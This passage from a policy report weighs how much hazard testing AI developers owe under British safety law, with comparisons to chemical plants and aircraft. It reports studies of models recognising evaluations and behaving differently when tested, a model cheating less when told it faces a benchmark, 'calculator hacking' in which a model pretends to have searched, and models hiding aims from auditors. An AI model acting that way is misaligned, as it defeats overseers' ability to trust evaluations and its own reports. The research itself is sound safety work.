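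That estimate is probably too low for an AI model. Both teams will find the easy hazards, and teams with the same training will tend to find the same things. Either effect increases the overlap between the lists and makes the search look more complete than it is. Neither method measures severity, so the five missing hazards could be trivial or could include the worst one. Still, the records take very little effort to keep, and a high rate of new finds is a good reason to doubt a claim that the search is finished.

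### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users send billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to account for this difference by getting more information from each test prompt. A model gives different answers to the same prompt, so it might refuse once but comply on the thousandth attempt. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A test set with no failures may still contain prompts with a relatively high elicitation probability.

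Most of the danger lies in the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and those probabilities rise fairly regularly as the number of prompts grows. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. The highest scores tend to fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. For example, they can use a test of 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 100,000.

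To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to elicit instructions for making the substance. They then made forecasts from small subsets of the prompts and compared them with the results from larger subsets. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sizes tested, forecasts were that accurate 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that assumed a bell curve gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

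Danger can accumulate across many prompts that are each unlikely to work. An attacker who sends 10,000 different prompts, each with a one in 10,000 chance of working, has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

The paper acknowledges that its method has limits. The method was tested only on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. In every experiment, the test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails.

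Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can go badly wrong even without such a change. They took prompts marked as toxic that users had sent to a public chatbot, and measured how likely each of eleven language models was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven. One cause they identify in theory is a rare type of prompt that happens to be missing from the small test set, because the model's responses to common prompts give no evidence of how it will respond to the rare type. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its worst failures become easier to predict. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, a password game and a simple grid world, but neither is much like a frontier model in use.

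Other researchers have tried to make rare failures common enough to count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, which often produce harmful answers, and then correcting for the difference from the real model. Eshra and colleagues work in stages, first finding prompts that come somewhat close to causing a failure, then looking near those for prompts that come closer. If each of four stages keeps a tenth of the prompts, the final group represents one prompt in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability that a model would ramble at great length. But they generate their prompts artificially, and they caution against reading the results as rates in real use.

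The largest comparison of predictions with actual use is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the model's last reply and had the unreleased model write a new one. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Where the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. On the types where they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and the prompts 54 per cent.

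The simulation did worse on exact rates. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the gap to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

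### Rounds that share a blind spot

The updating formula assumes that each round is a fresh chance to find the hazard. Suppose instead that the testers' methods always catch half of the hazards a model might have and never catch the other half. The average detection probability is still 0.5. But if the hazard had a 10 per cent chance of existing at the start, the first clean round lowers that to 5.3 per cent, and further clean rounds do not lower it any more. After three clean rounds, the chance is therefore still 5.3 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent under the formula.

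Real testing falls somewhere between these two cases, and it is hard to know where. AI testers often share prompts, tools and ideas about what could go wrong, and they may also share a grader. Williams and colleagues used versions of the same model to judge conversations before and after release, so both the forecast and the check on it would miss any type of misbehaviour that this model can't recognise.

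In 2026, OpenAI staff began using a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, and that the company paused access. Running those evaluations again would not have revealed the failures. OpenAI found them by letting a limited number of people use the model for real work.

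Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and all traffic from customers who build the model into their own software. The rule of three applied to their ChatGPT sample would therefore not cover a hospital that connects the model to its booking system. Use also changes after release, and new abilities make the sample less representative, because people will ask a more capable model to do things that nobody asked of the old one.

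### Models that recognise a test

A language model, unlike a mine roof, may behave differently when it is being inspected. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. If a hazardous model always behaved well in tests, the detection probability would be zero, and a clean result would not change the probability that the hazard exists.

Models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2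 classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of traditional test transcripts as tests, and 5.4 per cent of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

Those figures come from asking the model directly, but models also remark unprompted that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20 to 80 per cent during its training. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Counting such remarks gives a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models studied had internal activity that distinguished test prompts from real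 ones.

It is less settled whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment, lasting a couple of days, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 per cent against 53). Ten runs would almost certainly catch cheating at a rate of 34 per cent, but would have a nearly even chance of missing it at 7 per cent. The experiment used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

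OpenAI found the opposite pattern. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real work with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones, yet they did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The results seem to have depended on what the model guessed the test was for. Runs in which it correctly guessed that it should respect the warnings succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent when it took the warnings for an attack that it should resist. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test and real cases only approximately.

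Other results are just as mixed. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports an experiment in which ten models followed a rule more often when told that someone might be monitoring them, by 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark on being tested. Developers therefore cannot apply a standard correction to a clean result, and would have to measure the effect for each model and each kind of test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic did not do this in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did report that test awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of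 its audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

The most worrying case is a model that hides a hazard on purpose. Redwood Research argues that auditors should not expect to catch a model that usually knows when it is being audited and can conceal its aims without revealing them in its written reasoning. Redwood suggests testing directly for those abilities to decide how far to trust an audit. On this view, an audit that finds nothing is stronger evidence when the model is too weak to deceive the auditors. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

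More realistic tests help to some extent. In the simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But tests that resemble ordinary use mostly reveal the failures that ordinary use causes. To find a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, testers have to construct unusual situations, which are the easiest for a model to recognise as tests.

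## Weighing the cost of more searching against hazards nobody has found

The probability that a hazard exists and the chance that a test would catch it also determine what the next round of testing is worth. Suppose a developer treats that round as a safety measure, on a par with a prop under a mine roof. Its expected benefit is

$$B = p \times d \times L$$

$p$ is the probability, on present evidence, that the hazard exists, $d$ is the probability that the round would find it if it does, and $L$ is the loss the developer would avoid by finding it. Under the Edwards test, the developer would have to run the round unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to $B$. Each round that finds nothing lowers $p$, by the updating formula given earlier, so each further round is worth less than the one before, and eventually the developer may stop.

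This reasoning is by analogy, since HSE wrote its guidance on costs and benefits for physical safeguards and no court appears to have applied it to AI testing. If regulation 3 imposes a prior duty to look for hazards, as the cases suggest, the calculation matters mainly for searching beyond what a suitable and sufficient assessment requires. It could still help a court decide what was sufficient, because it is hard to judge whether a search was adequate without some idea of what further searching would have achieved.

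### What a finding is worth

The formula is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a result rather than before. A result that could not change the choice has no value. If a developer will release its model on the first of the month whatever the testers report, $L$ is zero and another round of testing is worth nothing. The developer also has to subtract the cost of acting on the finding. If a repair costs $1bn and prevents a loss of $9bn, finding the hazard is worth $8bn.

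A perfect test, with $d = 1$, would be worth $p \times L$. If a hazard has a 10 per cent chance of existing and finding it would avoid a loss of $8bn, no search for it can be worth more than $800m.

Information can also save a careful developer money. Suppose a safeguard costing $500m would prevent the whole loss. A developer that did no testing would have to install the safeguard even if costs and benefits were given equal weight, because the safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $800m. A perfect test would let the developer leave the safeguard out nine times in ten, cutting its expected cost to $50m, so the test is worth $450m to this developer.

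### A worked case

In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model has a certain serious hazard. Finding the hazard before release would avoid an $8bn loss, and each round of testing costs $100m. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.3m in 2003, so the loss is equivalent to several thousand deaths.

If each round has a 50 per cent chance of finding the hazard, the first is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $8bn, or $400m. If it finds nothing, the probability of the hazard falls to 5.3 per cent and the second round is worth $211m. If the search continues to find nothing, the third is worth $108m and the fourth $55m. At $100m a round, a developer that must search only while the benefit at least equals the cost must run three rounds. If it must search until the cost is more than ten times the benefit, it must run every round worth at least $10m. That means six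 rounds, because the sixth is worth $14m and the seventh $7m.

If each round has only a one in ten chance of finding the hazard, the first round is worth $80m, which is less than it costs. If benefit and cost count equally, the developer therefore doesn't have to test. If benefit counts ten times as much as cost, the developer has to run 21 rounds, because ten times the value of the 21st ($10.7m) is more than a round costs, and ten times the value of the 22nd ($9.6m) is less.

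| Cost may exceed benefit by up to | Rounds owed if each has a 50% chance of finding the hazard | Rounds owed if each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 3 | 0 |
| 2 times | 4 | 5 |
| 3 times | 4 | 9 |
| 10 times | 6 | 21 |

With the better test, the number of rounds depends only mildly on the disproportion factor, which is how many times greater than the benefit the cost may be. Each round that finds nothing roughly halves the probability of the hazard, so another round soon stops being worth its cost under any of these factors. With the weaker test, the probability falls slowly, and whether the developer has to test at all depends on the factor.

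The example counts one hazard, but a round of testing can find several. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* requires a dutyholder to count every risk that a measure reduces, even if the dutyholder was considering only one kind of accident. Suppose the model might also have a second, unrelated hazard, half as likely as the first and just as harmful. The weaker test would then be worth $120m in the first round and $109m in the second, so the developer would have to run two rounds at equal weight instead of none. A developer that weighs each hazard separately can therefore conclude that it need not test for any of them.

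The developer also has to compare cost and benefit round by round. If it treated the whole search as a single measure, paid for in advance, the ten-to-one factor would justify 79 rounds of the weaker test, at $7.9bn, even though almost all the benefit would come from the early rounds.

### How large the factor may be

Under the HSE checklist, inspectors divide a measure's cost by its benefit. If the result is greater than the disproportion factor, the dutyholder may leave the measure out. The checklist's example is a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, with a one in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE puts the benefit of removing the risk entirely at £9,283, using its 2003 values for deaths and injuries. It considers a factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. The company would have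 to justify using a smaller factor.

HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis report rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Under these rules, a safety measure could be required even if it cost up to 3 times its benefit for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high risks to the public.

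For a frontier model, the analogy suggests a factor near the top of that range when a missed hazard could hurt many people at once. HSE thinks the judgment should reflect the number of people who could die in one event, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. It also says that a higher factor for greater risks partly compensates for imprecise estimates. This matters for AI because risk estimates are worst for rare, very harmful events.

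The factor may soon change in the nuclear industry. In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed dropping gross disproportion. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it wanted secondary legislation that would require only that measures be proportionate, given the level of risk. Ministers will instead write a definition of "grossly disproportionate" into legislation for the industry, according to the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), which set a target of finishing by the end of 2026. They argue that a culture of risk aversion has stretched the ALARP principle beyond what is proportionate.

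If Parliament set a low factor and other industries adopted it, developers with weak tests would gain the most. In the worked case, lowering the factor from 10 to 2 would cut the rounds required with the weaker test from 21 to 5, but with the better test only from 6 to 4.

HSE also says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be a dutyholder's only argument, justify an intolerable risk or override a statutory duty. A developer therefore could not use the table to excuse a search that did not meet regulation 3.

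### When weak tests excuse the developer

At equal weight, the developer with the better test has to spend up to $300m, while the developer with the weaker one has to spend nothing. Taken alone, the calculation rewards poor methods, but there are several reasons not to accept that result.

Improving the tests is a safety measure. Three rounds of the better test would avoid an expected loss of $700m and cost at most $300m. A developer that had only the weaker test should therefore be willing to pay up to about $400m for the better one, even if a dollar of cost counted as much as a dollar of expected loss. HSE expects a dutyholder with several options to choose the one that leaves the least risk, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate, and will not accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper. By that reasoning, a developer would have to explain why it had not improved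 its tests before it could use their weakness to justify not searching further.

Repeating a weak test is also a poor substitute for using a better one. The 21 weaker rounds cost $2.1bn and leave a 1.2 per cent chance that the hazard exists, while three better rounds cost $300m and leave a 1.4 per cent chance. If a court knew only that the first developer had spent seven times as much, it could easily think that developer had searched far more thoroughly.

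A developer that is not required to test for a hazard must still take other precautions. The chance that the hazard exists stays at 10 per cent, so the developer has to weigh safeguards against an expected loss of $800m. It might have to limit the release to a few customers, or buy the $500m safeguard without knowing whether the model needs it. One clean round of the weaker test would lower the probability only to 9.1 per cent.

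The developer's own probability of finding a hazard may also be the wrong one to use. A court that followed Allison would use the probability that a competent test would find it, whatever tests the developer had run.

The economist Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed whether the law gives people who create risks enough reason to learn how large those risks are. In principle, strict liability does. A developer that must pay for any harm it causes, careless or not, bears the whole loss if it misses a hazard, so it will pay for information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.

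Under a fault-based rule, a developer's incentive to search for hazards depends on how the court judges its precautions. If the court considered only what the developer knew, the developer could avoid liability by staying ignorant. If the court considers what the developer ought to have known, a skipped test counts against it. Reasonable practicability works in the second way, as long as courts hold developers to what an adequate search would have found.

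Either rule works less well if the developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes. A firm with $2bn in assets can lose only $2bn, even if it causes $8bn of harm. The first round of the better test is worth $100m to that firm, a quarter of its value to society as a whole. A regulator that inspected the search before release could take the full loss into account.

### What counts as a cost

The simplest cost is money, which includes testers' salaries, outside evaluators' fees and computing time for long elicitation runs. The HSE checklist allows only costs that are necessary and sufficient for the measure, with "no gold plating", so a developer could not make a round of testing look disproportionate by costing the most expensive version of it. If testing finds a flaw before release, the savings from avoiding an emergency repair or withdrawal reduce the net cost of the test.

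When few people can do the work, the sacrifice in searching for hazards is larger than the salaries. A specialist who spends a month attacking a model cannot spend that month building safeguards for it. The Edwards test includes time and trouble in the sacrifice, so a developer could fairly count the lost work. But it would have to show that this work would also have reduced risk, and by how much.

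Delay is often the largest cost, but HSE lets companies count less of it than they might expect. A plant owner who stops production to fit a safety device may count output that is lost for good. If the owner will sell the output later, they may count only the interest on the late income and some operating costs. HSE gives the example of an oil field, where the oil stays in the ground while engineers work on the platform. But a newer AI model may replace a delayed one within months, so some of the revenue from a late release is lost for good. The developer could count that lost revenue, minus what it would have spent serving those customers.

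If lost production is a major reason for rejecting a measure, HSE also wants the owner to show that doing the work during planned downtime would not change the balance. The equivalent for a developer would be to show that it could not have tested while training the model, fixing other faults or preparing the launch. If a developer starts testing a week before the release date, every extra week of testing causes delay because of the schedule the developer chose.

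### The danger that testing creates

Testers look for dangerous abilities by giving a model the chance to use them, and the model may use them on someone outside the test. An agent meant to attack a practice network might find a gap in the test environment and break into a real company's computers. Having an independent body run the test does not remove the danger, because that body's test environment can have gaps too.

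When a safety measure moves risk from one group of people to another, HSE's rule depends on whether the hazard is the same. In one of its examples, a ventilation system protects workers by blowing fumes out over the neighbours. The hazard is the same for both groups, so HSE subtracts the neighbours' added risk from the benefit to the workers. In another, scaffold fans protect passers-by from falling objects, but the scaffolders risk a fall while fitting them. A fall is a different hazard from falling objects, so the employer has to control it separately. If the risk to the scaffolders would still be greater than the risk to passers-by after both had been properly controlled, the employer should not put up the fans.

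A test agent that breaks into a stranger's network resembles the ventilation system. The hazard is the model's ability to break into networks, and the test causes some of the resulting harm early, to people who never agreed to take part. The developer should subtract that harm from the benefit of the round. Suppose each round in the worked case has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500m of damage outside the test, an expected loss of $5m. At ten to one, the number of rounds required falls from six to five with the better test and from 21 to 17 with the weaker one. The expected loss hardly matters for the first few rounds, which are worth hundreds of millions of dollars with the better test, but it does matter when a developer keeps repeating a test that has little chance of finding anything.

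Some elicitation work, like the scaffold, creates a new hazard that needs its own precautions. When testers fine-tune a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, somebody could steal and use that version. In both cases, the developer should first ask whether it can contain the test better. The developer may add the cost of containment to the cost of the round, but containment usually costs far less than the testing would have to be worth for anyone to consider running it.

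### Invented probabilities

The 10 per cent in the worked case was arbitrary, and a real developer's figure for a hazard nobody has seen might not be based on much more evidence. A critic could object that the calculation only makes a guess look rigorous, and that a developer could choose whatever figure gave the answer it wanted.

A developer that stops searching after a fortnight has guessed that the remaining risk does not justify a third week, even if it never puts a number on that guess. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that sound engineering requires a number for uncertainty, even if it starts as a guess and is updated as the developer learns more. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They reviewed five developers' safety frameworks, as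 published by early 2025, and found that none provided for estimating probabilities and none properly allowed for tests that miss a capability. They want developers to answer, among other questions, how likely they are to overlook a dangerous capability and how likely they are to fail to detect one. These two questions are close to the terms in the formula.

A developer can also check how much the guess matters. Suppose the true probability could be three times lower or higher than 10 per cent. At ten to one, the developer with the better test would have to run four rounds at the low end and eight at the high end. With the weaker test, the range is 10 to 34 rounds. A doubtful starting figure therefore matters much more when the tests are poor.

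HSE resolves doubts of this kind in favour of safety. Its checklist notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the dutyholder has used the extreme value, a ratio of costs to benefits that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin is not a compelling reason to leave a measure out. A developer that could not justify using 10 per cent rather than 30 would have to plan for 30. Under guidance that HSE has since withdrawn, inspectors expected dutyholders facing large uncertainty to adopt any measure that looked reasonable at first sight. If nobody could estimate the risk, that would have been a reason to search more.

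### Losses with no known limit

Collman and colleagues also argue that AI developers cannot say how bad the worst case is. Engineers know roughly how many people a bridge collapse could kill, and it is fewer than a billion, but frontier developers don't know the limit for their systems, and some of them talk about human extinction. An infinite loss makes every further round of searching worth an infinite amount, as the earlier discussion of ALARP showed.

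A very large but finite loss lengthens the search much less. In the worked case, each clean round of the better test halves the odds of the hazard, so doubling the loss adds about one round. If the loss were a thousand times larger, $8 trillion instead of $8bn, the developer would have to run 13 rounds at equal weight instead of three, which adds $1bn of testing.

That reply assumes that each round is a fresh chance to find the hazard. If all the rounds miss it for the same reason, the probability stops falling, and a developer who follows the formula when the possible loss is huge will go on paying for rounds that cannot find the hazard. The larger the possible loss, the more of the budget should go to methods that fail in different ways, and to precautions that work even if the hazard remains.

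The calculation also cannot settle whether a developer should build the model at all. Collman and colleagues suspect that an honest estimate would show the total risk to be unacceptable, in which case the right response would be to stop. British practice partly supports this view, because HSE does not allow cost-benefit analysis to justify a risk above the tolerable limit. Above that limit, the calculation can show that a search was too short, but completing the search would not make it acceptable to proceed.

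### How much to spend on deciding

To use the formula, a developer has to estimate $p$, $d$ and $L$, and good estimates cost money. Deciding how much to spend on them is the same kind of problem, and so is deciding how to make that decision.

In practice the regress stops quickly because the amounts at stake shrink. In the worked case with the better test, a developer that stopped one round too early at equal weight would lose a net $8m in expected benefit, and one that ran a fourth round would waste about $45m. A study of whether three or four rounds was right could not be worth more than that, and a study of how to design that study would be worth even less. Similarly, HSE does not expect a detailed analysis for many ALARP decisions and reserves more rigorous analysis for major health and safety issues.

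The detection probability is worth more effort to estimate than the other two quantities. At equal weight, it determines whether the developer in the worked case must run three rounds of searching or none, and the developer can measure it, at least for hazards it knows how to plant.

### Losing ground to rivals

A developer might say that the real cost of another month of searching is losing customers to a competitor. It might add that the competitor tests less, so the delay would leave the public using a more dangerous model.

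British safety regulators give the first argument little weight. They don't consider ability to pay, and ONR, the nuclear regulator, holds all dutyholders to the same standard regardless of their size, resources or influence. By analogy, a developer that is behind its competitors would have to do as much testing as the leader. If every developer has the same duty, each faces similar delays and much of the competitive loss disappears.

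HSE also counts only costs that the dutyholder itself bears. The public's loss from waiting another month for a useful model would not count, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would include it. This is a weakness if the model would help to treat disease, for example. To deal with a similar problem in nuclear power, the government plans to let ONR consider climate, economic growth and national security when it regulates. A public body would then weigh the wider benefits, rather than a company that could weigh them in its own favour.

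The argument about a more dangerous rival is harder to answer. HSE asks dutyholders to assess only risks that they can control or whose consequences they can reduce, so one company could not use another's poor testing to excuse its own. But if British law bound one developer and not its foreign competitors, the delay from further testing could move customers to a less well-tested model. HSE's wish for a level playing field assumes that every company is subject to the same rules, and no regulator has authority over every frontier AI developer. A legislature could reasonably take this into account when deciding how much testing to require and whether to wait for agreement with other countries. Letting each developer make that judgment for itself would be risky, because every developer can name a rival it considers less careful.

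## How chemical plants, aircraft, medicines and automated vehicles set the depth of hazard studies

A developer needs to estimate how likely a hazard is to exist before it can work out what the next round of testing is worth, but it has little evidence for that estimate when the model is new. Chemical companies, aircraft manufacturers, drug companies and the makers of automated vehicles have faced this problem for longer and rarely solve it with a formula. Their regulators and standards bodies mostly tie the depth of a hazard study to something known before the study begins, such as how much chlorine a site holds or what would happen to the passengers if a part failed. They also have rules for when a study is finished, and they accept, some more openly than others, that it will miss something.

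### One pipe in a chemical plant

The guide words of a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) are easiest to follow on a single pipe. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) uses the example of an imaginary refinery that recovers kerosene garages have used to clean engines. A tall column separates the dirty kerosene by boiling it. The kerosene enters the column through a pipe called L0, which has a valve operated by a flow controller.

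A HAZOP team usually has five to eight members, including engineers who designed the plant and someone who will run it. The chair should know the method well and be independent of the operator. The team marks L0 on the plant's diagram, and the designer explains what it is for. The chair then goes through the guide words one at a time. Each suggests a deviation, a way the pipe might depart from its intended operation. The team works out what could cause the deviation, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. The results for L0 are as follows.

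| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | Too much kerosene enters the column | The flow controller develops a fault | The liquid rises and cools until the heater reaches its limit; liquid then floods the heater's outlet pipe and the column stops working | Fit a separate high-flow alarm; the instrument engineer is responsible |
| Less | Too little kerosene enters | The feed pump fails or a valve jams | The column heats up and its liquid level drops, but the heating system can cope | No action |
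| No | No kerosene enters | As above | As above | No action |

This example contains a slip. In the plant description, kerosene reaches the column by gravity from a holding tank, so there is no feed pump to fail. A real team working from an inconsistent description could just as easily miss a pump that did exist. The Department lists accurate information first among the things that make a HAZOP effective.

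The team finds a less obvious hazard when it applies "reverse flow" to the condenser, where kerosene vapour turns back into liquid. As the column cools after a shutdown, it will suck in air through a vent, and at the next start-up the air could form an explosive mixture with the vapour. After further study, the designers add a steady bleed of nitrogen during shutdowns. The team also finds a hazard in one of its own proposed remedies, an extra tank to hold the hot heating oil as it expands. Moisture could get in through the tank's vent and cause steam explosions when the oil heats up again.

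Once the team has discussed every guide word for a pipe, somebody highlights that pipe on the diagram as finished. After the last pipe in a section, the team goes through a second list for the whole section, with entries such as "start up", "breakdown" and "toxicity". The search ends when the team has applied both lists to the whole diagram, even if it found something new near the end. An outsider can check from the records that the team completed these steps, but not how carefully it thought about them.

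The Department's guidelines say that the choice of guide words greatly influences whether a HAZOP finds the faults, so their claim that the guide words ensure the team will explore every conceivable departure from the design is too strong. The team may also reject causes that it considers too unlikely.

### Proportionate depth at major-hazard sites

In Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) cover sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Operators of the largest sites must submit a safety report, which HSE assesses with the environmental regulators. HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for highly flammable liquids sets out how much analysis assessors should expect. The guide is older but still listed in HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides*.

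The guide bases the depth of the analysis on the severity of the worst possible accident and the risk that remains with existing precautions in place. Assessors look at the size of the tanks, the properties of the liquid, the number of people on site, and any homes, schools or hospitals nearby. At a low-hazard site, a description of the hazards and a comparison with recognised codes is enough. As severity and remaining risk increase, HSE expects the operator to sort accidents into bands of likelihood and severity, and at the highest levels to estimate frequencies and casualties numerically. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, similarly required deeper analysis the closer a risk was to the intolerable limit.

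This largely avoids the circularity of using a search's findings to decide how deep the search should go, because anyone can count the tonnes of petrol and the houses beyond the fence before the analysis starts.

Proportionality lets an operator vary how deeply it analyses major accidents, but the operator still has to look for all of them. HSE tells assessors that a report fails if it overlooks a way a major accident could happen, and a single death is enough to meet the threshold for a major accident. If a tank could overflow in six ways, the report has to deal with all six. An operator may work out the consequences of one accident on behalf of several similar ones, as long as it has identified them all and chosen a fair representative.

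Assessors may set aside some accidents as incredible. HSE gives the examples of a meteor strike, terrorist activity and the simultaneous failure of several independent safety systems, and otherwise leaves assessors to use common sense. But it does not accept an unsupported claim that a particularly severe accident has less than a one in a million chance of happening if the accident would involve a failed component, an operator's mistake and a safeguard out of service, each of which is ordinary enough on its own.

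Common sense has underestimated a hazard at least once. In December 2005, petrol vapour exploded at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire and did serious damage well beyond the site. Official investigators found the blast was much stronger than the accepted understanding of vapour clouds in open areas could explain. HSE was still working out what to require, so it added a note to its guide telling assessors to get separate advice on petrol.

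HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable in design* advises those responsible for complex plants to consider using several assessment techniques rather than trusting one to find everything. HSE also expects a new plant to be no riskier than the best existing plant that does a comparable job.

An operator can sometimes stop searching early. Rushton and Finch, who advise companies on these reports, write in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* (2018) that looking for further measures may be disproportionate if recognised good practice covers the full scope of an activity. They add that, on a strict reading of Asquith's judgment in Edwards, only a justification prepared before the accident will help the defendant. An operator would therefore have to record its reasons for stopping when it stops.

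### The American five-year rule

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relies more on fixed rules. Its 1992 process safety management standard applies to any process that holds more than a listed quantity of a listed chemical, or 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. The company must analyse the hazards of that process by HAZOP or another suitable method, with a team that includes an employee who has worked with the process. The company chooses the depth of the analysis, which must suit the complexity of the process.

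At least every five years, a team must update and revalidate the analysis to match the current plant. British operators must also review their safety reports at least every five years. Over that time, a plant's equipment and working practices will have changed in ways the old diagram doesn't show. The team doesn't have to start from nothing each time. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024) gives guidance on the "delta HAZOP", which focuses on changes, and includes a test of whether that shorter method is suitable.

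A list of chemicals is easy to apply, but its value depends on how well its drafters chose them. In 2002 the US Chemical Safety Board reviewed 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions and found that more than half involved chemicals that the federal rules did not cover. Many substances are harmless alone but dangerous when mixed with others.

### Aircraft: severity sets the rigour

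Aircraft manufacturers start by listing what the aircraft's systems do, such as braking the wheels, and asking what would happen if each function failed or operated when it should not. They classify each failure as having no safety effect or as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and need the American and European regulators to accept the classification. A catastrophic failure normally means losing the aircraft and killing several people. It has to be "extremely improbable", which the regulators interpret as about one in a billion flight hours or less, and no single fault may be enough to cause it.

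The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough arithmetic in the European regulator's guidance. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators did not want new aircraft to be worse, so they assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failures, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours.

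No one can test to a standard of one failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of meeting it, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. For physical parts, engineers combine the known failure rates of components and add backups where the combined rate is too high. Software has no equivalent rate because it doesn't wear out. A fault is either in the code or not, and it causes harm when particular circumstances trigger it.

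The industry therefore sets the amount of checking for software instead of a failure probability. Under DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept, the severity class determines the software's level. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. Level B has 69, C has 62, D has 26, and E, for software that cannot affect safety, has none. The levels differ partly in how thoroughly testers must exercise the code. Suppose the software lets the brakes on the wings deploy only if the wheels are turning and the aircraft is on the ground. At Level A, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. At Level C, they only need to run each line at least once.

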